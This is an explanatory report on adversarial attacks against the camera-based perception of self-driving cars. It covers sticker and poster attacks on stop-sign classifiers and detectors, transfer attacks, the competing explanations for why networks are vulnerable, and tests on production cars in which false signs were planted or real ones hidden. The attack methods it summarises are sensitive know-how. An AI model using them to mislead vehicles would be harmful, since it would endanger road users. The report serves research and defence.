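# Adversarial attacks on the vision systems of self-driving cars, and what safety assurance and hardware platforms can do about them

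## How does a self-driving car see, and what is an adversarial input?

A self-driving car sees the road through cameras, usually with radar and sometimes with lasers as well. Neural networks turn the camera images into information the car can act on, such as "stop sign, 30 metres ahead". A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical parameters, which developers fit to example images instead of writing rules by hand. These networks are accurate on ordinary scenes, but they can be fooled by adversarial inputs, which researchers have studied since 2013. An adversarial input is an image, or an object in front of the camera, that someone has deliberately altered so that the network gives a wrong answer while a person sees nothing odd, or only a few stickers.

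An adversarial input could make a self-driving car's software miss a stop sign, whereas in a photo album it would only mislabel a picture. How much a missed sign matters depends on the systems between the camera and the brakes.

### One frame, from lens to brake

The classical design is modular. Chi, Msahli and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, describe a typical system as a chain from sensors through perception and planning to control. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h and its camera delivers 30 frames a second. The car moves a little under half a metre between frames, and each frame goes through roughly these steps.

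The image sensor first captures light, and an image processor then adjusts brightness and colour and reduces noise. This processing doesn't need a neural network, but it changes the input to any network that follows.

A classifier labels a picture of one object, while a detector must also find the objects in an image. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) explains that YOLO v2, a widely studied detector, divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, 1,805 in all. For each box, it outputs a position and size, the probability that the box contains any object, and a probability for each of 80 classes. The software then discards boxes that score below a threshold and removes overlapping duplicates. Other networks label every pixel, which works better than boxes for lane lines and drivable road.

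A tracker then links detections across successive frames, so a sign missed in one frame can stay in the record. Tracking can also prolong a mistake. *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Wang, 2024) describes an attack that corrupts only a few frames but leaves the tracker wrong after the detector has recovered. Sensor fusion combines the camera's results with those of other sensors, in an order that varies between systems. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar measures distance with radio waves, typically out to about 200 metres, and works better in rain and snow. These sensors can confirm that a solid object stands at the roadside, but they can't read the word on it.

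The stages after perception do not process images. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning selects a manoeuvre and a path, and control converts the path into steering, drive and braking commands. The planner works from the list that perception produces, so if the stop sign is missing from that list and no stored map supplies it, the planner has no information that would make it stop for the sign.

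Some newer systems replace most of this chain with a single model that takes camera images and outputs a path. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also handles text and often produces a written reason for the path. Engineers can train such a model on the driving itself rather than on intermediate labels. However, they lose the object list, which was a natural place to check for errors, and an attacker can now change the path without making the software misidentify anything. Many real designs fall between the two approaches.

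### Who has to notice the mistake

The usual terms for driving automation come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from the engineering association SAE International. It defines six levels of automation. For this report, the columns on who watches the road and who takes over matter more than the one on who steers.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the system cannot cope |
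|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must respond when asked |
| 4 | System | System | System, within set conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System, in all conditions a human could manage |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving, and in the standard, the term automated driving system (ADS) applies only to them. The "set conditions" are the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances the manufacturer designed the feature for. The manufacturer also determines the level. Automatic emergency braking also depends on perception, but it has no level because it intervenes only for a moment.

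At Level 2, the driver is responsible for noticing when the car misreads a sign. SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a one-page chart for the public, states that "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". People do not always perform this duty, and the full standard covers this case. A driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, but is neglecting the role.

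At Level 3, the person may look away but has to take over when the system alerts them that it has detected a failure or is about to leave its ODD. A network that misreads a doctored sign has not broken down, and the car may still be within its ODD, so under these definitions the error need not trigger an alert. At Level 4, there may be nobody in the car to take over, so the system has to catch the error itself or stay safe despite it.

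### Who supplies which layer

A driving platform, such as NVIDIA DRIVE, consists of the in-car computer that runs a carmaker's driving software, the computer's system software, and a reference set of sensors. The chip maker supplies the processor and usually its low-level software. A software developer trains the networks and writes the planner. The carmaker chooses and mounts the sensors, connects the computer to the brakes and steering, and sells the car. If the car belongs to a driverless taxi fleet, an operator maintains and dispatches it.

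One company can fill several of these roles, and some chip makers also offer driving software. The division still matters because the weakness described here is mainly in the trained networks, so a network can give a wrong answer even when the processor running it works correctly.

### The formal definition

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the stock illustration: a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then mislabels a second picture that looks identical to a human. The mathematical version asks which small change to the picture does the most damage. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker tries to solve

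$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)$$

Here *x* is the original image, written as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The correct label is *y*, say "stop sign". The network's parameters are *θ*, and they stay fixed during the attack. The loss *L* is a number that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label. It is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The attacker adds a change *δ*, a list of the same length as *x*, chosen from the set *S* of allowed changes. The adversarial input is *x + δ*.

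Developers train the model by adjusting *θ* to reduce *L*, whereas an attacker leaves *θ* unchanged and alters the image to increase *L*.

Whether an input counts as adversarial depends on *S*. Researchers often let every number in the image change by at most a small amount *ε* (epsilon), so *S* contains all *δ* whose largest entry, ignoring sign, is no bigger than *ε*. An attack can succeed even when *ε* is very small. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of its day, with an *ε* equal to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

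Under this definition, a claim that a network is robust means little unless we know the *S* for which it holds. Attackers only approximate the maximum, so a failed attack does not prove that every attack would fail. Mądry and colleagues make this point about the whole field.

### Attacks on the road

An attacker who can edit the image file inside the computer can make a tiny change to every pixel. An attacker at the roadside cannot edit the file, and a camera would probably not register so faint a change on a printed sign. Physical attacks therefore use a different *S*, which allows large, visible changes but only within a limited area. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that is optimised to mislead a network and placed in the scene. It has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change, and it can use only colours that a printer can reproduce.

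Attackers may try to cause different errors. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the hiding attack, which makes a detector miss a real object, from the appearing attack, which makes it report an object the attacker has chosen. A third kind of attack swaps one label for another, so that the detector reports a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Within a single frame, hiding seems harder, because the attacker has to push every candidate box over the object below the threshold, while creating a false object takes only one box above it.

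An attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as their goal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. The black-box attack that matters most for cars is the transfer attack, in which the attacker designs a pattern using a model they have access to and then uses it against a different model that they don't.

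Carmakers keep their networks confidential, so a white-box success rate is better evidence of a network's worst case than of what a vandal could achieve. *A comprehensive survey of physical adversarial vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers still design most physical attacks in the white-box setting, then test whether they transfer to other networks. Chi and colleagues point out that secrecy gives only partial protection, because an attacker can practise on open-source driving software or buy the same model of car.

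Natural corruption is unintended degradation such as fog, glare or sensor noise, and it is a separate problem from adversarial input. A network can tolerate a good deal of it and still fail against a much smaller change that someone chose. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the two on handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. Driving many kilometres in bad weather is therefore weak evidence about attacks, because it only samples the possible disturbances, while an attacker searches for the worst one.

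### The altered stop sign

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning; Vassilev and colleagues cite work from 2004 on getting messages past spam filters. The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who in 2013 made almost invisible changes to photographs that caused an image classifier to label them as ostriches. They found that many altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Biggio's group independently found a similar method the same year. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that such images could be produced with a single calculation that took little computing power. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues applied the idea to road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017, presented at a conference in 2018), putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign.

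The team built two sign classifiers. The first, trained on American signs, classified 91% of its test images correctly, and the second, trained mostly on German signs, 95.7%. The researchers used full knowledge of each network to compute stickers meant to make it classify the sign as a particular speed limit. They photographed the sign with the stickers on it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away. The stickers produced the intended label in all 15 images for the first classifier and in 80% for the second. For the moving test, they fixed a smartphone to a car and drove towards the sign on a straight track, starting about 250 feet (76 metres) away and travelling at up to 20 mph (32 km/h). They ran the classifiers on every tenth frame. The attack success rate, meaning the share of those frames classified as the chosen speed limit, was 84.8%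 for the first network and 87.5% for the second.

Those percentages come from testing a classifier alone. The car carried the camera but ran no driving software, so the experiment did not test tracking, fusion, planning or braking. It did not include a detector either. The researchers cropped the sign out of each frame by hand and gave the crop to the classifier. When they cropped less precisely, the classifier output the chosen label less often, on average in 70% and 60% of cases. The researchers left black-box attacks as an open question.

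The attack had not been tested on a detector, so Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the attack team's own pictures and videos through two off-the-shelf ones, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detected the altered signs about as well as genuine ones. The researchers explained that a neat crop removes most of the effect of distance and angle, whereas a detector draws its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern keeps landing in a different place. They added that no application needs a classifier for closely cropped road signs. They said nobody had yet shown that detectors could be fooled, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

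Within a year, Eykholt and colleagues had adapted the method to detectors. In their 2018 follow-up, YOLO v2 missed an outdoor stop sign in 72.5% of video frames when an altered poster covered it and in 63.5% when it carried stickers. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN, which it was not designed to attack, but in far fewer frames outdoors (40.2%) than in the laboratory (85.9%). These attacks worked only to about 30 feet (9 metres), and the team left tests on moving vehicles to future work. A car at 60 km/h needs 20 metres to brake on a dry road, according to a figure cited by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, so to stop in time it would have to detect the sign before coming within range of the attack. Their own patterns worked at up to 25 metres, with outdoor success rates above 60% against YOLO v3 and above 78% against Faster R-CNN. Success in those tests still meant a wrong output from the detector,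 which is several steps before the car's braking.

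## Why can a printed pattern mislead the neural network?

An image network reaches its answer by combining thousands of pixel values. An attacker who can work out how it combines them can shift all the values at once in the most harmful direction, which ordinary noise almost never does. Researchers broadly agree on this, but they still disagree about why trained networks are so vulnerable.

### Many small changes that add up

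The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which is where Goodfellow and colleagues began. Such a classifier multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, and a high score means, say, "stop sign". Suppose the attacker may change every input by at most *ε*. To raise the score as far as possible, they add *ε* wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the score up, and the total rise is

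$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

where *w*ᵢ is the weight on input *i*. The limit on each input stays the same however large the image is, but the sum grows with the number of inputs.

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, every weight has size 0.02, and *ε* is 0.01. Each input changes by 1% of its range, which a person would hardly notice, but the score changes by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.02 = 2. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, raising the score from −1 to +1 raises the probability of "stop sign" from 27% to 73%.

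If each change keeps its size but has a random sign, most of the changes cancel. The average effect is zero, and the standard deviation is 0.01 × 0.02 × √10,000 = 0.02. The aligned change therefore has a hundred times the typical effect of the random one, even though each input changes by the same amount. Random noise would need an *ε* of 1, the whole range from black to white, to have a typical effect of 2.

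This helps to explain the gap that Szegedy and colleagues found between noise and attacks, and why tests with noise say little about attacks. Thousands of noisy images would produce shifts of around 0.02 and, for practical purposes, never one near 2. Training on noise doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network for handwritten digits and made it misread 89.4% of the images. After they trained the same kind of network with random noise of the same size as the attack, it still misread 86.2%. (Training on attacked images, a defence that a later section covers, brought the figure down to 17.9%.)

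A deep network is not linear, but an attacker can treat it as roughly linear close to a given image. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the error grows as each pixel changes, so it can stand in for the weights. In the notation of the previous section, Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method sets

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

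The vulnerability doesn't depend on the network being deep. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which the method raised to 99% at an *ε* of 0.25.

A patch works through the same sum, but makes large changes to a few inputs. In the example above, a patch that covers 400 of the 10,000 inputs produces the same shift of 2 if it changes each of them by 0.25.

### Competing explanations

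Real networks may not be linear enough for this to be the main cause. Goodfellow and colleagues thought they were, partly because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested a prediction of this idea, that an image and its attacked version should fall within a single region where the network behaves as a linear function. They fell in different regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Attacks that take many small steps, adjusting direction each time, also work better than one straight step, which a purely linear account does not easily explain. Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) proposed instead that the boundary between two classes tilts along directions in which real images hardly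 vary, so that it runs close to the data.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the cause lies in the data. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y·f(x)* is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. They claim that ordinary photographs contain many useful features that aren't robust. People don't notice these features, but training optimizes only for accuracy, so the network learns them along with the robust ones.

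In their main experiment, they altered images very slightly until a standard network assigned each to a different class, then relabelled each image with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right, which is hard to explain unless the tiny alterations carried real information about the classes.

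The reverse experiment has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that mostly contained robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a network with some resistance to attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, but their network classified only 2.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on attacks directly. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained fragile features.

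*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a third, geometric account. It examines how many independent directions are spanned by the set of all images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions. For a standard network, the set for a class such as "cat" extends in about 3,060 of them, while real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20. Most of the images that the network confidently classifies as cats look like static to a person. Because the set fills nearly the whole space, it lies close to every point in it, so any photograph of a truck is close to an image that the network would classify as a cat.

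They worked this out for a simplified case where the set is an ellipsoid with *d* dimensions in a space of *D*. The average squared distance from a random image to the set is about (*D* − *d*)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. With *D* = 3,072, this average falls from about 500 to about 50 as *d* rises from very low to *D*. The theory predicts that networks with smaller sets should resist attack better, and Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks. Even the most robust networks had sets of about 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, though, and the training that makes a network robust might shrink these sets as a side effect.

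Two papers from 2025 trace the problem to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share directions. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can slightly change many overlapping features at once so that these small effects add up, as in the linear sum described earlier, but inside the network. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more overlap generally meant more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of such training on overlap, which they measured indirectly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) likewise concludes that superposition is enough to make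 a network vulnerable, but does not show that it is necessary.

There is no consensus yet, and these accounts could all be partly right. Crawford and colleagues draw what may be the most useful distinction for road signs, between attacks that exploit fragile features of the data and attacks that exploit a flaw in one particular trained network. They applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to attacked images. Attacks from a standard method kept their false label about 95% of the time. When attacks were built not to fool other networks, the network returned to the correct label in about 86% of cases. A printed pattern has to survive changes of angle and colour, so the patterns that work outdoors probably rely mostly on features of the data. However, this is an inference from small digital images, and nobody in these studies tested it on a road.

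### Surviving print, distance and light

To keep a printed pattern working as the view changes, attackers optimise it for many possible views at once. Wang, He and colleagues, in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, a paper for the AAAI conference of 2026, credit the method to Athalye and colleagues (2018). Its name is expectation over transformation, and in their setting it amounts to

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\log P_\theta\big(y^{*} \mid R(x, p, t)\big)\big]$$

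Here *p* is the pattern, *x* is an image of a scene, *t* is a set of viewing conditions, and *y\** is the output the attacker wants. *R* is a rendering step that draws the pattern into the scene under those conditions, and 𝔼 means the average over scenes and conditions. The software can't compute that average exactly, so it picks a few random conditions, adjusts the pattern slightly to work better under them, and repeats. A pattern that works only from straight ahead scores badly on average, so the process replaces it with one that works tolerably from many positions.

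In *The Outline of Deception*, for example, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) drew four variations at each step, with rotations of up to 15 degrees either way and changes of up to 10% in size, 20% in brightness and 10% in contrast. They also avoided extreme colours, which printers reproduce badly. These measures give no assurance about conditions outside the ranges used.

Their pattern is a thin ring around the edge of a traffic sign, which leaves the number or symbol in the middle untouched and covers less than 10% of the image on average. In digital tests, where the attacker knew the model, its best success rates against four sign classifiers were between 80% and 92%. For the physical test, they printed signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. The classifier they had targeted misread 78.3% of the photographs. Because the distances were very short and the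 researchers cropped each photograph before classifying it, the test shares the weakness that Lu and colleagues found in the early stop-sign work.

Wang and colleagues attacked harder targets, six detectors that use several cameras to locate objects in three dimensions. Their pattern, AdvRoad, is a 2 by 4 metre poster that lies flat on the road and looks like asphalt. It is an appearing attack, which makes the detectors report a vehicle that isn't there. A planner may dismiss an object that appears in only one or two frames, so the poster has to keep working as the car approaches. The rendering step uses the camera's geometry to give the poster the right size and perspective at each position.

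They built the poster in two stages. First they trained a generator to produce images that look like road surface and deceive the detector. Then they adjusted its output to suit a particular scene. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre when the poster was 7 to 10 metres from the car. On recorded driving scenes, success rates ranged from 37.3% to 62.6% across the six detectors. Without the second stage, the rate for the detector with the highest figure fell from 62.6% to 23.4%.

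The control tests make these numbers less striking. A poster of a real car photograph fooled that detector 30.4% of the time. Against another of the six detectors, it succeeded 45.1% of the time, compared with 49.1% for AdvRoad. So part of the problem is that a camera-based detector can mistake a flat picture of a car for a real one. A human driver would spot the photograph much more easily than AdvRoad, which is the advantage Wang and colleagues claim for their design.

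They also printed a poster and tested it on a detector they had trained for their own camera. The poster worked in 49.4% of attempts in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. Wrinkles in the fabric mattered less, with a success rate of 40.2%.

### Why patterns transfer, and why they often don't

Fragile features may help explain why transfer attacks work. If these features belong to the data, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones, and a pattern that exploits them will work on several networks. Blind spots peculiar to one network should not carry over to others. Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation by training five network designs on the "mislabelled" images they had made with one network. Attacks transferred most often to the designs that learned most from those images.

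How well an attack transfers to other networks varies widely. Ji and colleagues' ring fooled its target classifier in 78.3% of photographs and three other classifiers in 43.3% to 51.7%. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger drop for SIB, the appearing attack that Zhao, Zhu and colleagues published in 2018. Ma, Wang and colleagues pasted SIB's false stop signs into 1,000 digital scenes. The attack succeeded in 98.6% of the scenes against YOLO v3, the detector they used to design it, but in only 0.5% to 20.4% against seven other detectors.

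An attacker can try to make a patch work across networks by designing it against several at once. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised a single patch, AdvAD, against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, adjusting the balance between the two during training so that neither dominated. They also blanked out random parts of the patch during training so that its effect would not depend on a few pixels. They measured the damage by mean average precision, a standard score that falls when a detector misses objects, reports ones that aren't there or places boxes inaccurately.

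| Patch over each object | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.9 | 47.0 | 56.9 |
| Older patch, designed on YOLOv5 alone | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| AdvAD | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |

These scores are percentages for a large collection of everyday photographs. Only the SSD column measures transfer for AdvAD, because the patch was trained against the other two detectors. The drop from 56.9 to 32.1 is substantial, but the older patch achieved most of it. Zhu and colleagues also printed their patch and photographed it in real scenes, but they published example pictures without success rates, so it is hard to assess how well the printed patch works.

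Ma and colleagues developed an attack called DiffSign, which uses a text-to-image model (software that makes a picture from a written description) to create images that resemble graffiti or a logo, such as a ghost on a sign-like background. During generation, they steered the model towards images that YOLO v5 detected as a stop sign or a speed limit, and away from readable text such as "STOP". In the same digital test that SIB had failed, the false stop signs succeeded against all eight detectors, at rates from 42.0% to 100%.

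For outdoor tests, Ma and colleagues printed the images as posters 60 centimetres across and filmed them from up to 30 metres away. The detector reported the intended sign in 83.3% of frames overall. False speed limits worked in more than 96% of frames in all light conditions, but false stop signs fell from 85.4% in sun to 47.8% at night. They also drove two production cars past the posters, ten times for each set-up, and the false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of passes. This figure measures recognition by the car's sign-reading system, not whether the car braked.

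DiffSign's developers admit that they don't really understand why it transfers so well. In one test, they removed different features of a stop sign from the description. Without the word "STOP", only 19% of people took the image for a stop sign, but the detector still reported one 82% of the time. Without the octagonal shape, the figures were 35% and 62%. Even with shape, colour, text and pattern all removed, the detector reported a stop sign in 54% of cases. This fits the idea that networks and people rely on different features. Another possible explanation is that the images keep enough of a sign's outline and colour to look like one. In a separate survey of 121 people, 21% thought they saw a real sign.

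### What is particular to driving

A car on a public road has to process whatever its cameras capture, whereas most systems that use image recognition have some control over their input. Ma and colleagues point out that a false sign could appear on a billboard, the back of a van or a pedestrian's shirt, so an attacker doesn't need to touch a real sign or the car. Attacks with projected light, covered in a later section, leave nothing behind.

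Cars of the same model and software version also normally run the same network with the same weights, so a pattern that fools one car will probably fool others that pass in similar conditions. Human drivers misread signs too, but they don't all share one weakness that an attacker can study in advance. A low average error rate across a fleet is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because the errors could all occur at the same junction on the same day.

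Once a manufacturer knows about a pattern, it can retrain the network to ignore it. Wang and colleagues tried this with two extra rounds of training on known posters. The attack success rate fell below 2% for an older, garish poster that always looks the same, but stayed around 20% for AdvRoad, whose generator can keep producing new versions. Retraining also changes weights that the network uses for every other scene, so it may recognise pedestrians or ordinary signs less well than before. Engineers therefore have to revalidate the model before releasing it to the fleet, and until then the cars on the road keep the old weights.

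## Do these attacks work on cars already on sale?

Some do, but published attacks fail far more often on production cars than in laboratory tests. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large-scale test on production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign and hiding attack, which is meant to stop the car from detecting the sign, and two worked. Attacks that make a car report something false have had more success, probably in part because of how cars store the signs they have detected.

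### Thirty combinations, two successes

Before this test, the evidence on commercial sign readers came from two papers, each of which had tried its attacks once on a single car model. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they drove. One car could display only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both, which gives five pairings of car and sign type.

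The team tested six patterns on each pairing, all of them transfer attacks. They used each of three published methods to design one pattern on YOLO v5 and one on Faster R-CNN. The first method, RP2, is the detector version of the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues. The second is the hiding version of SIB, by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues. The third is FTE, a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues that had already fooled one production car of an undisclosed model.

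None of the three attacks had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. On the detectors used in the original papers, the rebuilt attacks succeeded in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of cases, compared with the published 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain why they failed on the cars.

In each run, the team drove towards the sign from about 50 metres away. An attack counted as successful if the car's display did not show a stop sign before the car reached it, or a speed limit sign as the car passed it. When the signs were unaltered, every car displayed them in time on every run.

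Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, the one that could read both kinds of sign, and worked in all three runs. One was RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN, and the other was SIB designed on YOLO v5. When the team swapped the design models, both attacks failed on that car, and no pattern hid the speed limit sign from it. The overall success rate was 6.67% (two in 30), whereas the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%.

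The published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and was one of the two that succeeded. The low average also understates the risk to owners of the vulnerable car. The right pattern hid a stop sign from that car in three out of three attempts, so it did worse than most academic detectors. Wang and colleagues reported this to the manufacturer but could not establish the cause. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or that new detector designs take a long time to reach production.

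### How much the test can tell us

Three runs per combination give only a rough estimate of how often an attack works. If an attack works with probability *q* on each run, it fails three times in a row with probability (1 − *q*)³, which falls to 5% only when *q* reaches 0.63. So at 95% confidence, three failures are compatible with an attack that works up to 63% of the time. By the same reasoning, three successes are compatible with one that works only 37% of the time.

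Pooling the runs narrows the range but requires stronger assumptions. The three cars resisted every attack across a total of 54 runs. If the attacks had the same success rate in every run, that rate would be at most about 5%. However, the patterns and cars differ, and repeated drives past the same sign in the same light are hardly independent.

Wang and colleagues say they did few runs for practical reasons. Testing 14 signs three times each took more than two hours per car, and with 30 runs per sign the afternoon light would have changed completely. They also note that results never varied within a combination, so a few more runs would probably have given the same answer. That seems right for the conditions they tested, but the runs provide little evidence about other conditions.

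The team tested only in narrow conditions, on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, at the site's speed limit of 5 mph (8 km/h). At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 mph, so its camera has about six times as long to detect the sign. Hiding attacks were therefore probably less likely to succeed in this test than on an ordinary street. The effect of the weather is less clear, because bright light can make both the sign and a printed pattern more legible.

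The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This looks generous, because the figure counts all sales by the five candidate brands, although the researchers drove only one model from each of four. They could rule out map data as an explanation for the failed attacks. The tests used temporary signs on a car park roof, which no map contains, so the cars must have read them with their cameras.

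### Why one clear view of a sign can be enough

While investigating why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues found a design feature they call spatial memorisation. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car passes that position, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than 3 seconds.

The researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for 1 or 3 seconds, removed the sign, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the spot where it had been. On three of the four cars, the display behaved as if the sign were still there. A speed limit appeared when the car passed the empty spot, while a stop sign stayed on the display until the car passed it. The fourth car, which recognized only stop signs, did not retain the sign in any trial.

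This changes what an attacker has to achieve. To hide a sign from a car with this design, the attack has to work at every moment when the system might otherwise detect the sign. To plant a false sign, it has to work only once. Suppose there are *n* such moments during the approach, and the attack works at each of them independently with probability *p*. Then

$$P_{\text{hiding}} = p^{\,n}, \qquad P_{\text{appearing}} = 1 - (1-p)^{n}$$

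With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 10, the hiding attack succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of approaches, while the appearing attack succeeds in practically all of them. Under this model, even an appearing attack that works at only 10% of moments succeeds in 65% of approaches.

Independence is a strong assumption. An attack that works on one view of a sign tends to work on another view from nearly the same place, and if all ten moments were perfectly correlated, both attacks would succeed with probability *p*. Real approaches to a sign fall between these two extremes, so the formulas exaggerate the gap between the attacks, but which attack is more likely to succeed does not depend on independence.

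Wang and colleagues turned the idea into two measures that anyone can calculate from ordinary detector tests. They divide the approach into *k* bands of distance and measure *f*ᵢ, the share of frames in band *i* in which the attack works. With *d* for the distance at which the detector normally first detects the sign, *v* for the car's speed and *t* for the shortest detection that the system will store, the measures (with a small change of notation) are

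$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} f_i^{\,d/(kvt)}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1-f_i)^{\,d/(kvt)}$$

for hiding and appearing attacks respectively. The quantity *d*/(*vt*) is the number of detection moments in the whole approach, and dividing it by *k* gives the number in each band. Over 30 metres at 30 mph, there are about 2 moments if *t* is one second and about 45 if it is a twentieth of a second. At 5 mph, the same 30 metres contain at least 13, which supports the suspicion that the car park test was hard on hiding attacks.

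The experiments showed only that one second was long enough for a car to store a sign, so the team averaged its results over values of *t* from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The team printed the three hiding attacks for stop signs, measured them outdoors against academic detectors, and calculated success both ways.

| Hiding attack | Known detector, average over frames | Known detector, SysHA | Six other detectors, average over frames | Six other detectors, SysHA |
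|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

FTE shows that the losses come from weak performance at particular distances. Against the detector it was designed on, it worked in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres and 74.5% between 25 and 30 metres, but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres, a gap that an average hides. One such gap is enough to defeat the attack in a product, because the system detects the sign there and remembers it.

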